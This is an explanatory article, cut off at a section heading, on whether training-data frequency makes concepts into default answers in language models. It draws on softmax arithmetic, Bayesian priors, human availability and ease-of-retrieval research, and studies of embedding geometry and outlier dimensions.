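# Training-Data Frequency and Default Concepts in Language Models

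## What it would mean for a concept to be a default

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting what comes next in a very large collection of human writing. Some names, brands, places and ideas appear in that collection far more often than others. Training frequency is how often a word, name or concept appears there. Researchers in several fields have asked whether a high training frequency turns a concept into a default. A default is an answer that a model falls back on whether or not it fits the question, and whether the people who wrote about it were praising it or complaining.

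*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) contains a simple example from shopping advice. In May 2026, a user asked ChatGPT which face moisturizer was best, without mentioning skin type, budget or allergies. ChatGPT named CeraVe Moisturizing Cream as the safest pick for most people, saying that it has no fragrance, dermatologists recommend it and it works for sensitive skin.

CeraVe is a big brand and presumably appears often on the web, but the reply alone does not show that this frequency is why the chatbot named it. The cream may simply be a good answer. The chatbot may also have used a live web search, since the reply included a shop listing with 4.8 stars from some 187,000 reviews. Chu and Hou note that chatbots can draw on such searches as well as on what the model learned in training. Distinguishing these explanations requires some idea of how a model gets from a question to a name.

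### How a model arrives at a word

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. *Tokenization with Split Trees* (Schmidt, Krumdick and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "Kentucky" becomes "Kent", "uck" and "y".

Each token has a row in a large table, and the numbers in that row are its embedding. A list of numbers like this is a vector, which you can picture as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so their table has that many rows. As Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIDE*, a standard model uses the table only once, at the start. Every later layer works on the result and mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, until the vector at the last position represents the whole text so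 far.

At the far end sits the unembedding, a table that again holds one vector per token. (Some models use the same table at both ends.) The model compares its final internal state with every row by taking the dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If h is the internal state and u(i) the unembedding vector of token i, then

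p(i) = exp(h · u(i)) / Σⱼ exp(h · u(j)).

If three tokens score 4, 2 and 1, their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and their probabilities are roughly 84, 11 and 4 percent. The software then picks the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their scores, so adding a fixed amount to one token's score multiplies its odds against any other token by the same factor in every context.

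Researchers who want to know which words lie close together inside a model usually use a different measure, cosine similarity. It is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on their directions and ranges from −1 to 1. The vectors (2, 1) and (4, 2) point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1, but their dot products with an internal state of (2, 1) are 5 and 10. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) stress in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* that a model picks its next token by dot product and softmax, whereas researchers apply cosine comparisons to its vectors from outside.

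All these numbers come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text and adjust it to reduce its errors, so a name that appears a million times can influence those adjustments a million times. In post-training, they tune the model using example answers, people's preferences between answers, and rewards. This second stage can also make the model favour a concept for reasons unrelated to its frequency.

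### How lopsided the counts are

Word frequencies in ordinary text are extremely uneven. According to Zipf's law, the word at rank r in a frequency list occurs roughly 1/r times as often as the most common word. In one million-word sample of American English, "the" makes up nearly 7 percent of all words, and "of", the second most common word, makes up about half that. The text that modern models learn from is just as skewed. Schmidt and colleagues counted about 58.5 million distinct word-like strings in a large English web collection, and the 10,000 most common accounted for 86.5 percent of all occurrences.

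Zipf's law is a rule of thumb. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 texts from Project Gutenberg, a free library of digitised books, and even the best version fitted only a little over 40 percent of them. The general pattern, in which a few words are very common and most are rare, matters here, but the exact curve hardly does. Names follow this pattern too. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, an open model, a few countries such as the United States and France appear very often, while the great majority of the 215 countries and territories on its list are far rarer.

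### Three claims under one word

Someone who calls a frequent concept a default may have any of three claims in mind, and they need different evidence.

The fallback claim is that a model chooses frequent concepts when the prompt does not determine the answer, as with the bare request for a face cream. To test this, a researcher can offer options that match in every stated respect except the name, shuffle their order, and see whether the model's choices follow the training counts. Choosing rare and common names equally often would be evidence against the claim, as would choices that follow something that only correlates with frequency, such as quality. The cleanest test is to change the counts and retrain the model, which takes a lot of compute for anything but a small model.

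Now let the shopper add that she wants a cream without ceramides, the fats that CeraVe builds its products around. If the model still names CeraVe, that is a point for the override claim: that a model chooses frequent concepts even when the prompt or the facts point elsewhere. One such slip proves little, because models mishandle instructions for all sorts of reasons. A fair test runs both ways. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time when the common option is the correct one, and 70 percent of the time when the rare option is. The gap is the evidence. If the two figures matched, the claim would fail for that task. (Chu and Hou try both situations on skincare brands, with identical products and with a better but unknown rival.)

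The centrality claim, which concerns geometry rather than the model's answers, is that frequent concepts lie close to many other concepts in the model's internal space. To test it, one can list the ten nearest neighbours of every concept and count how many lists each concept appears on. The average count is always ten, so a concept on several hundred lists would be central in a straightforward sense. The claim would be false if common and rare concepts appeared on equally many lists. A pattern that appears under one distance measure but not another would be harder to judge because, as Nielsen and colleagues explain, in spaces with many dimensions a point can end up on many lists for reasons unrelated to meaning.

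One of these claims can be true without the others. A model that uses familiar names only when it has no other information would support the fallback claim and refute the override claim, and most people would call that behavior sensible. Centrality could also exist without affecting anything a user reads.

### When leaning on frequency is right

Suppose that frequency does sway a model's answers. That need not be a fault. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, describe a model's background knowledge as a prior, a term from Bayesian statistics. An answer's prior is the probability it has before one takes the particulars of the prompt into account. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence:

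p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h),

where h is a candidate answer and d the data. With two candidates it is easier to work in odds: the odds before the evidence, times the strength of the evidence, give the odds after it.

Suppose the name Paris means the French capital 50 times as often as it means the town in Texas. A text says that someone drove to Paris in a pickup truck, which is ten times as likely if the writer means the town. Fifty divided by ten is five, so the odds still favor the capital by 5 to 1. Suppose the text says instead that the driver left Dallas after breakfast and arrived before lunch, which is 1,000 times as likely if the writer means the town. Then the odds favor the town by 1,000 to 50, or 20 to 1.

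The numbers are invented, but a reader who guessed "France" in the pickup case would be right to rely on frequency. Something similar holds for single tokens in real models. Nielsen and colleagues found that a model's top prediction was correct more often when it was one of the very frequent tokens that the model keeps among its likely candidates across many contexts.

In the Dallas case, two different mistakes could lead a model to name the wrong Paris. A model that in effect counted its prior twice would calculate 50 × 50 / 1,000 and put A ahead 2.5 to 1. A model that treated the clue as weak, worth 10 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1, would put A ahead 5 to 1. An observer could not tell from a single answer which mistake the model had made. Telling them apart takes a series of prompts that vary the prior and the evidence separately. With softmax scores, the correct calculation uses addition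 instead of multiplication. Being 50 times as common adds 3.9 points to A's score relative to the other Paris, and the Dallas clue subtracts 6.9.

A model can also do the arithmetic correctly but start from the wrong prior. How often "Paris" means the capital is the right prior for interpreting the word, but how often people mention CeraVe is a poor guide to whether it suits a particular person's skin, because mentions also depend on advertising and shelf space. A model that always gives the most likely answer will also never give B when the odds are 5 to 1 in favor of A, though B is right in one case out of six. That may be the best policy for one user, but across a million users it means A makes up all of the answers instead of five-sixths of them.

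### Attractors, strictly and loosely speaking

Writers on this subject often call a default an attractor. The word comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which studies what happens when one applies a rule to its own output over and over. Strictly, an attractor is a state that a repeated process moves towards from many starting points. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, spell this out for paraphrasing. If P is one round of paraphrase, then

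T(n+1) = P(T(n)),

and the series of texts may come to rest at a fixed point, which P leaves unchanged, or go round in a limit cycle. The starting texts that lead to a given end make up its basin of attraction. In their experiments the texts tended to alternate between two forms. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, use the word in much the same way for conversations between two copies of one model, which drift towards a region characteristic of that model across a range of topics.

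People use "attractor" loosely to mean any answer that a model gives often. CeraVe could be an attractor only in this loose sense. When people ask a model the same question in a thousand fresh chats, no answer feeds into the next, so there is no process that could converge.

The strict and loose senses of "attractor" meet in an experiment by Zhu and Griffiths. They told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, a man's current age and had it predict how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction, asked again, and continued for twelve rounds. If every prediction is a random draw that obeys Bayes' rule, the answers gradually stop depending on the starting age and settle into the prior. The strict attractor here is therefore a distribution of answers, not a single answer, and it is the same background expectation that people usually mean when they speak loosely of attractors.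 However, the argument requires the model to sample its answers, and may fail if the model reports one fixed best estimate each time. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines how to distinguish these two patterns. The method also doesn't show where a prior came from, and checking whether it matches training frequency requires counting occurrences in the training data.

### What exactly to count

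Token counts don't measure how often a concept appears. "Kentucky" may be three tokens, each of which also appears inside other words. A concept can also have many names. The United States is also called the U.S., America and, in many sentences, just "the country". Names can be ambiguous too, as with "Dove", which is a bird, a soap and a chocolate bar. Zipf also observed that more frequent words tend to have more meanings, and *Zipf's laws of meaning in Catalan* (Català, Baixeries and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this for Catalan. Raw word counts are therefore likely to mislead for the most frequent words, which is where the supposed defaults are.

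*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates entity frequency, which counts mentions of a thing under any name, from surface frequency, which counts its mentions under one particular name. The counts come from software that links stretches of text to Wikipedia entries. This kind of linking seems worthwhile, since in *LMEnt* (2025) it was better than plain name searches at finding relevant passages for both famous and obscure entities.

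Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted names and aliases across the 7.4 trillion tokens of training data behind the OLMo 3 models. They first had GPT-4.1 remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, because a vast number of ordinary pronouns would otherwise have been counted as mentions of the country. Removing these aliases presumably produced an undercount, since some of the discarded mentions did refer to the country.

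Most developers do not publish their training text, so many studies use substitutes for training-data frequency. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match, between how often entities occur in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and how often they occur in Dolma, an open training set. Mozafari and colleagues found a much higher average rank correlation, 0.76, between Wikipedia page views and training counts. But they had kept only the 200 most and the 200 least mentioned entities of each type, and leaving out the middle inflates the correlation. It was 0.41 among the most mentioned entities alone and 0.10 among the least mentioned. Page views can therefore be used to distinguish a famous brand from an obscure one, but they are a weak basis for ranking two famous brands and close to useless for ranking two obscure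 ones.

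## How frequency and ease of recall shape human judgement

Psychologists were counting words decades before anyone trained a language model, because word counts predict how people behave. When people press a key to indicate whether a string of letters is a real word, they respond faster to "table" than to "tabard". They also start to pronounce "table" sooner when reading aloud. This difference between common and rare words, called the word-frequency effect, is often tens of milliseconds. Response times fall roughly with the logarithm of a word's frequency, so going from one occurrence per million words to ten helps about as much as going from ten to a hundred.

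How quickly people recognise a word may depend on how many different contexts it appears in, rather than how often it appears. Suppose "tariff" and "goblin" each occur 100 times in a collection of books, but "tariff" appears in 80 of the books and "goblin" in only four fantasy novels. The two words are equally frequent, but "tariff" has greater contextual diversity, as Adelman, Brown and Quesada (2006) called it in *Contextual Diversity, Not Word Frequency, Determines Word-Naming and Lexical Decision Times*. They compared the two measures on six sets of response times, three from naming words aloud and three from deciding whether a string was a word. Greater diversity made people faster even after they accounted for frequency, but higher frequency did not speed responses once they accounted for diversity. The result held for all three text collections they used for the counts.

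This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every repetition of a word strengthens the memory of it. Adelman, Brown and Quesada suggested that memory instead favours words a person is likely to need, and a word that has come up in many settings is likely to come up in the next one.

A count of a name's mentions in training data does not show how widely they are spread. A brand mentioned once on each of a million pages has the same training frequency as a brand whose million mentions come mostly from its own catalogue, but people would probably find the first more familiar. Human response times do not show whether a model treats the two brands alike, because pretraining includes every mention, even the fiftieth on the same page.

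### Lasting and temporary accessibility

Psychologists use the term accessibility for how readily a stored idea comes to mind, whatever the reason. An idea can be accessible because a person has encountered it often or recently.

*Category Accessibility and Impression Formation* (Higgins, Rholes and Jones, 1977) is the best-known demonstration that words encountered a few minutes earlier can affect judgement. In what they believed was a study of perception, students had to remember certain words while naming colours. Some had flattering words such as "adventurous" and "self-confident", while others had unflattering words such as "reckless" and "conceited". Then, in a supposedly unrelated study of reading, they all read about Donald, who had climbed Mount McKinley and driven in a demolition derby, and was thinking of crossing the Atlantic in a sailboat. Students who had remembered the flattering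 words tended to describe Donald more favourably. Flattering and unflattering words that did not apply to his behaviour, such as "neat" and "clumsy", had no such effect.

Donald's behaviour was open to either reading, so the recently used words determined which one students chose. This resembles the fallback claim. The experiment does not show that students would have called Donald adventurous if the description had clearly contradicted it.

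Higgins and other psychologists later used the term "chronic accessibility" for the lasting kind, which comes from long experience. A language model has rough equivalents of both. The words in the prompt correspond to the colour-naming task, and training frequency to a lifetime of exposure. Many experiments on "availability" in language models vary only the prompt.

### Judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind

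Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. They called this the availability heuristic. Repetition makes things easier to remember, and people using the heuristic reason in the opposite direction, from easy recall to high frequency. Tversky and Kahneman thought that this usually works, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

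People can sense this ease quite accurately. In one of the experiments, 28 people worked through categories such as flowers and Russian novelists. For some categories they had seven seconds to estimate how many examples they could name in two minutes, and for others they had two minutes to name them. Across 16 categories, the average estimate and the average number named correlated at 0.93.

In a famous experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often in first or third position in English words of at least three letters. All five are more common in third position, and a typical text has twice as many words with K in third position as words that start with K. Yet 105 of the 152 people chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate for each letter was that it appeared twice as often in first position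 as in third. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people can easily search their memory for words that begin with K, such as "kitchen", but struggle to search for words with K as the third letter, such as "ask" and "like".

This experiment is a poor example of people favouring what they encounter most often, although textbooks often use it to illustrate the pull of the familiar. The participants had read far more words with K in third position than in first, so exposure alone should have pushed them towards the right answer. On Tversky and Kahneman's account, they answered wrongly because it is easier to recall words by their first letter than by their third.

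Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories repeated well-known experiments, replicated the error in about 2,900 people, with an average bias of half a standard deviation, according to *Availability*, an entry in FORRT's online register of replications. The cause of the error is less certain, because twelve of the twenty English consonants are more common as the first letter of a word than as the third. Someone who knew only that, and guessed "first" every time, would get all five letters wrong without trying to recall any words.

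Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, took up this objection with a wider set of letters, comparing first and second positions in German words. They first measured ease of recall by giving 131 students ten seconds at a time to write down words with a given letter in a given position. For every letter, the students typically produced at least as many words with it in first position as in second. In German text, of the words with C in one of the two positions, about 10 percent have it first, while for G the figure is 99 percent. People who judged by ease of recall should therefore have leaned towards the first position for every letter. Instead, their judgements mostly followed the true proportions, although they overestimated the low ones and underestimated the high ones. They seem to have picked up the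 frequencies simply by reading.

Tversky and Kahneman tested how the fame of names affects recall and judgements of frequency. They played people recordings of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some recordings had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, such as William Fulbright. Others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. One group wrote down the names they could remember. On average, they recalled about two-thirds of the very famous names (12.3) but well under half of the others (8.4). A separate group of 99 people judged whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

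These listeners had presumably met Elizabeth Taylor's name many times before, and that exposure distorted their judgement of a list they had only just heard. This looks like a human case of override, but a split of 19 to 20 gives almost no evidence to a listener who isn't counting, so there was little for fame to override. A list of ten famous women and 29 obscure men would have been a much better test of whether fame can outweigh a clear difference in numbers.

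People can also overestimate how often two things occur together because they already associate them. Tversky and Kahneman played people a list of word pairs in which "knife" and "fork" came up together as often as "head" and "fork", but people judged that pairs of related words had come up more often than unrelated pairs.

### Ease of recall and amount recalled

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990) pointed out in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* that the famous-names result has two possible explanations. The listeners may have judged by how easily the famous names came to mind, or by the names they could recall, most of which were famous. Separating the two explanations requires a task in which recalling more items feels harder.

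Schwarz and colleagues asked 40 students at a German university to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or else unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness on a ten-point scale. Most people can easily think of six such occasions but struggle to reach twelve. Students who described assertive behaviour rated themselves 6.3 on average after six examples and 5.2 after twelve. Those who described unassertive behaviour rated themselves 5.2 after six and 6.2 after twelve. If the students had judged themselves by how many examples they recalled, both differences would have gone the other way. The result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students passed it. Schwarz and colleagues also had judges rate the last examples on a sample of the lists, to check whether people had padded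 the long ones with weak examples, and found no sign of this.

In a third experiment, 78 students did the task while listening to meditation music, which the researchers said would help them remember either assertive or unassertive behaviour. Students who could not attribute the ease or difficulty of the task to the music rated themselves as before, at 5.6 after six assertive examples and 4.5 after twelve. Students who could attribute it to the music showed the reverse pattern, with ratings of 3.9 after six examples and 4.8 after twelve. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people use the feeling of ease as information about themselves unless they have another explanation for it.

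Later researchers ran hundreds of experiments with this design. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect on average. They estimated that publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often than failed ones, could account for up to a third of it. In the standard version of the experiment, people's own reports of ease explained between a third and a half of the effect, so something else must also have contributed.

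Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), an article on a blog about replication in psychology, is far more sceptical. Its author reanalysed the same data, giving larger samples more weight, and also analysed a new set of 128 published tests. In both cases, the estimated effect was practically zero after a correction for publication bias. About 83 percent of the published tests had succeeded, but the author estimated with a statistical model that only about 8 percent of all the tests researchers had run would succeed.

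The answer depends a good deal on the choice of correction, and one common method leaves the effect in Weingarten and Hutchinson's data almost unchanged. Two direct replications of the assertiveness experiment are stronger evidence against the effect. Neither found it, and one used a representative national sample of 1,323 people. People have firm opinions about their own personality, so a passing feeling of ease may do little to change them. The Replication Index article allows that ease might matter more when people have less information, such as when shopping. In three experiments with unusually strong results, shoppers who had recalled a few low-priced items thought a store was cheaper than those who had recalled many did.

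The claim that the feeling of ease shapes people's judgements is therefore the least well-supported part of the explanation of human judgement. The finding that people remember famous names better than obscure ones does not depend on it.

### Why a good memory would favour what is common

Psychologists disagree about whether habits like these are faults. Gerd Gigerenzer, one of the three researchers behind the German letter study, argues that rules of thumb work well in the settings they suit and lead to errors when people apply them elsewhere. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes his argument and reports that most researchers take a middle position, regarding the errors as by-products of otherwise useful mental processes.

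Anderson and Schooler (1991) offer a stronger defence in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*. They argued that a memory with limited resources should keep readily available whatever the person is most likely to need next. They then measured this likelihood in New York Times headlines, adults' speech to young children, and Anderson's email. For the headlines, they counted how often a word had appeared over 100 days and checked whether it appeared the next day. A word's chance of appearing rose with the number of past appearances and fell with the time since the last one. The curves closely resembled those that psychologists had found for human remembering and forgetting.

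Common and recent things are more likely to come up again, so it makes sense for memory to keep them handy. Seeing the name CeraVe often is therefore a reason to remember it, but not a reason to prefer the cream.

Frequency also isn't the best predictor of what comes to mind. Griffiths, Steyvers and Firl (2007), in *Google and the Mind*, showed people a letter and asked for the first word they could think of that began with it. To predict the answers, the researchers used data from an earlier project in which people had read a cue word and written down the first related word that occurred to them. If people answered "dog" when they read "leash", there is a link from "leash" to "dog". Thousands of such links make a network, much like the network of links between web pages, so the researchers could apply PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank pages. In its simplest form, the score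 r of word i is

r(i) = Σⱼ r(j) / k(j),

where the sum runs over every word j that leads to i, and k(j) is the number of different words that j leads to. A link counts for more if it comes from a word that itself scores highly, and for less if that word has many other links to share its score among. Suppose two words with scores of 0.10 lead only to "dog", while four words with scores of 0.02 lead only to "dune". Then "dog" scores 0.20 and "dune" 0.08, even though "dune" has twice as many incoming links.

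PageRank predicted people's answers better than word frequency did. It had an advantage because the association data came from a task much like the one it was predicting, whereas the frequencies came from printed text. But it also did better than a simple count of incoming links, which came from the same association data. A word's position in the network therefore seems to matter beyond how often people read it.

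Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2005), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Semantic Networks*, proposed an explanation for why some words have so many links. In the networks they studied, one of which also came from word associations, most words have few links and a small number have very many. They reproduced this pattern with a simple model of growth. The model chooses an existing word, with a higher chance of choosing one that already has many links, and connects the new word to some of the words in that neighbourhood. A child who learns "dog" early will later connect "poodle", "kennel" and "leash" to it, so "dog" has more years to gain links than a word learned at fifteen. Steyvers and Tenenbaum also showed how words that are used often could gain more of the new links.

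This is only a loose human counterpart to the centrality claim. Links in an association network are not distances in a vector space, and Steyvers and Tenenbaum argued that the vector-space models of their day did not reproduce the pattern they had found.

### What carries over to language models

Anderson and Schooler's account fits language models well. They thought that human memory tracks the probability that an item will be needed next, and pretraining adjusts a model to predict the probability that a token will come next. In both cases, past frequency is useful evidence, but recent context can outweigh it.

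People and language models are less alike in the order they learn words. Children learn "dog" years before "greyhound", and in Steyvers and Tenenbaum's account, "dog" is connected to so many other words because of that head start. Developers generally shuffle their training text, so both words appear from early in training, but "dog" appears more often.

No one has demonstrated a counterpart to felt ease in a language model. A person can notice that a name was slow to come to mind and draw a conclusion from that. A standard model passes every token through the same layers, so a rare token takes no longer to produce than a common one. (A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can spend more words on a hard question, but that is a different kind of effort.) The probability a model assigns to a token is a possible counterpart, but researchers would have to show that the model uses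 this probability as evidence of how common something is, separately from the content it has produced. Schwarz and colleagues tried to separate ease from content in people with their lists of six and twelve examples.

This gap weakens the comparison less than it might seem to, because the evidence for felt ease is weak in people too. Producing common names more readily, and then building an answer from those names, does not require any feelings.

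Researchers have tested language models for the availability heuristic, but many of these tests have little to do with training frequency. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 200 invented management situations. In the availability test, a model estimates the probability of an outcome, then answers the same question in a separate conversation with a recent example of that outcome added to the prompt. The score reflects the difference between the two answers, so a rise from 40 to 50 percent would count as 0.2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.13 on average for availability and 0.60 for anchoring, the pull of a number mentioned beforehand.

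Both versions of the question concern the same outcome, so its frequency in the model's training text is the same for both. Subtracting one answer from the other therefore removes most of the effect of training frequency and leaves the effect of the added example. Like the colour-naming task, the test measures temporary rather than chronic accessibility. A high score may not be a fault. A manager who learns that a supplier missed a deadline last week has some reason to expect another delay. The added example is likewise new evidence in the Bayesian sense, and a model would be wrong to ignore it completely.

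In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 with a story about two phones. Phone B is cheaper and experts rate it slightly higher, but the boss's brother bought one and it broke within a week. They reported that the anecdote wrongly influenced the model, and that people showed a similar effect. The result may be evidence of how models weigh anecdotes against ratings, but it cannot show whether they prefer famous products, because the phones were identified only as Phone A and Phone B.

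*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a category of biases called "Information Processing & Salience", for which it cites Tversky and Kahneman as well as Schwarz and colleagues. In this category, it measures how often a model's choice between two options depends on which one comes first, which was 30 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the model. A separate experiment on the models' internal states used prompts explaining that people recall vivid or recent events more easily. One version adds that such events often feel more common than they are, while the other warns that ease of recall is an unreliable guide. A simple classifier could tell from a model's internal state which version it had just been given. This shows that the model's internal state differs between two pieces of advice about ease of recall, but it does not show whether anything is easy for the model to recall.

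Running the original human experiments on a model would raise other problems. A model processes text as tokens instead of letters, so a wrong answer about the position of K might only show that it lacks information about the spelling. The classic experiments may also be in the model's training data, or its developers may have corrected the answers. Suri and colleagues found that ChatGPT consistently failed a well-known puzzle from Tversky and Kahneman's later work, but it answered correctly the day after Suri wrote about the failure on social media.

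The famous-names experiment would be easier to adapt to language models. With a model whose training text is public, researchers could choose names by their counts in that text, mix common and rare ones in a list, and ask the model whether the list contains more men or women. They could then widen the gap between the numbers of men and women, well beyond the original 19 and 20, until name frequency stopped changing the answer.

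## What word frequency does to a model's internal vectors

Training frequency can affect a model's answers only through the numbers that training adjusts. The most direct effect is on the two tables of token vectors. In a model that keeps the tables separate, a token's row in the input table changes only when the token appears in the training text. Suppose "table" and "tabard" are both single tokens, and "table" appears two million times while "tabard" appears 2,000 times. The row for "table" then gets a thousand times as many corrections.

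The unembedding works differently. The softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability at every position, so every row changes at every step, even for tokens that are nowhere in the text. Let t be the token that really came next, and η the size of a training step. Under the simplest training method, the row of token i changes by

Δu(i) = η × (c(i) − p(i)) × h,

where c(i) is 1 if i is the correct token t and 0 otherwise. The correct token's vector moves towards the internal state h. Every other vector moves away from h, and it moves further if the model thought that token likely. Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third was correct. Leaving η aside, the third vector moves by 0.9 towards h, while the first moves 0.7 away and the second 0.2.

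### Why rare tokens crowd together

The vector for a token that makes up one in a million tokens of text moves towards the internal state once for every 999,999 times it moves away. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) argued that this imbalance pushes the vectors for rare words into the same region of the space. They examined a translation model that used the same table of word vectors for input and output, and found that almost every pair of vectors had a positive cosine similarity. Plotted in two dimensions, the vectors formed a narrow cone, whereas those from word2vec, an older method, spread out in all directions.

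Gao and colleagues start their mathematical argument with a word that never appears in the training text, so training only moves its vector away from internal states. Suppose a direction v exists for which v · h is negative for every internal state h. Moving the vector along v then always reduces the model's error, so the best position is infinitely far out. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the internal states, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, does not include the origin. In two dimensions, this means you can draw a line through the origin with all the states on one side. Gao and colleagues showed that a normalisation step common in language models makes such a direction likely to exist. They also proved that, under some conditions, the best position for a very rare word is close to the best position for an absent one. Two rare words are missing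 from nearly all the same sentences, so their vectors end up near each other.

This account is awkward for the centrality claim, since it gives rare words the crowded neighbourhood.

It is also incomplete because it barely covers the size of each push. A model usually gives a rare token a tiny probability, so each push is tiny too. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that the movements at each step add up to zero, as 0.9, −0.7 and −0.2 do in the example above. Under the simplest training method, the average of all the vectors therefore doesn't move. Yet earlier work had traced most of the cone to a shift in this average. When researchers subtracted the average from every vector, the vectors spread out almost evenly.

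Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk blame Adam, the method most developers use to train language models. Adam divides each adjustment by the square root of the average square of recent ones. For token vectors, this average square turned out to be roughly proportional to the token's frequency. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam therefore multiplies its adjustments by a factor 100 times larger. The scaled adjustments no longer add up to zero, so the whole table drifts away from the origin.

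To test this, they trained pairs of models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, one with ordinary Adam and one with a version that uses the same scaling for every token. In the smaller models, the average vector was 63 to 82 percent as long as a typical vector under ordinary Adam, and 1 to 3 percent as long under the new version. Cosine similarities also matched human ratings of word similarity better under the new version, with correlations of at least 0.55, compared with at most 0.16 under ordinary Adam.

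The models' performance hardly changed. For example, two versions of a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 44.6 and 44.7 percent on a set of standard tests. The layout of a token table can therefore change a great deal with little effect on what the model can do, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's behavior from its geometry.

### Vector length and shared directions

A longer unembedding vector gives a token larger scores, positive or negative, for the same angle to the internal state. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's models, whether common tokens had longer vectors depended on the training method. Common tokens tended to have shorter vectors under ordinary Adam, with correlations between length and frequency of −0.41 to −0.66, and longer ones under the modified version, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.87. Length carries information about frequency in both cases,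 but using length alone to identify common tokens requires knowing how the model was trained.

Frequency also shows up in a few directions that all the vectors share. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) studied static word vectors, which represent each word by the same vector in every sentence. In every set they examined, the words had a large component in common, with the average vector between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word's. After they subtracted this average, much of the remaining variation lay along about ten of the 300 dimensions. A word's position along the top two largely reflected how common it was.

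Mu and Viswanath then removed the average and the top two or three directions from two popular sets of vectors, word2vec and GloVe. On seven tests of word similarity, agreement with human ratings rose in 13 of the 14 comparisons, mostly by a few points or less. Cosine similarity had apparently been partly measuring word frequency, which made it a less accurate measure of meaning.

Modern language models have a frequency direction too. One way to find it is to break the embedding table into principal components, the directions along which its rows vary most, and then combine the components that track the logarithm of token frequency. This works in 18 open models and variants, including chat and code models, with up to 70 billion parameters. A token's position along this direction typically correlates at about 0.9 with its log frequency. In models with two separate embedding tables, the direction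 appears in both.

Those frequencies came from OpenWebText, a public web collection used in place of the models' real training text. The correlations were weakest for the CodeGemma models, whose training text probably resembles OpenWebText least. The highest correlation came from a check with known training text, which used two small models trained to predict the works of Shakespeare one character at a time. However, each of these models has only a few dozen tokens, and it is easy to find a direction that fits so few points.

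A model may contain a direction that tracks word frequency without relying on it much. Shifting the final internal state of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, along this direction makes the model output more common or rarer words. In a case where the model would have answered "Paris", shifting toward common words produced "London" and then "New", and shifting toward rare words produced "Cologne". But the shifts had to be very large compared with those that work for other directions.

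Removing dimensions from larger models has a much clearer effect. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) used 50,000 Wikipedia passages to look for outlier dimensions in eight models. These are positions in the last layer's vector that hold extreme values for at least half of all inputs. Pythia-12B, an open research model, has 36 of them out of 5,120 dimensions. When the researchers set these 36 to zero, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 43 to 34 percent, and the number of different tokens it predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only the 36 and zeroed the rest, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, most often "the".

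Outlier dimensions thus raise the scores of very common tokens, and the other dimensions can outweigh them when the context calls for a rarer word. Five of the eight models clearly followed this pattern, while the OPT, Gemma and Stable LM models mostly did not. The tokens that benefit most are words like "the" and "in", so the result does not show that a famous brand gets the same help. (Single neurons can also raise frequent tokens.)

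### Whether common words are close to one another

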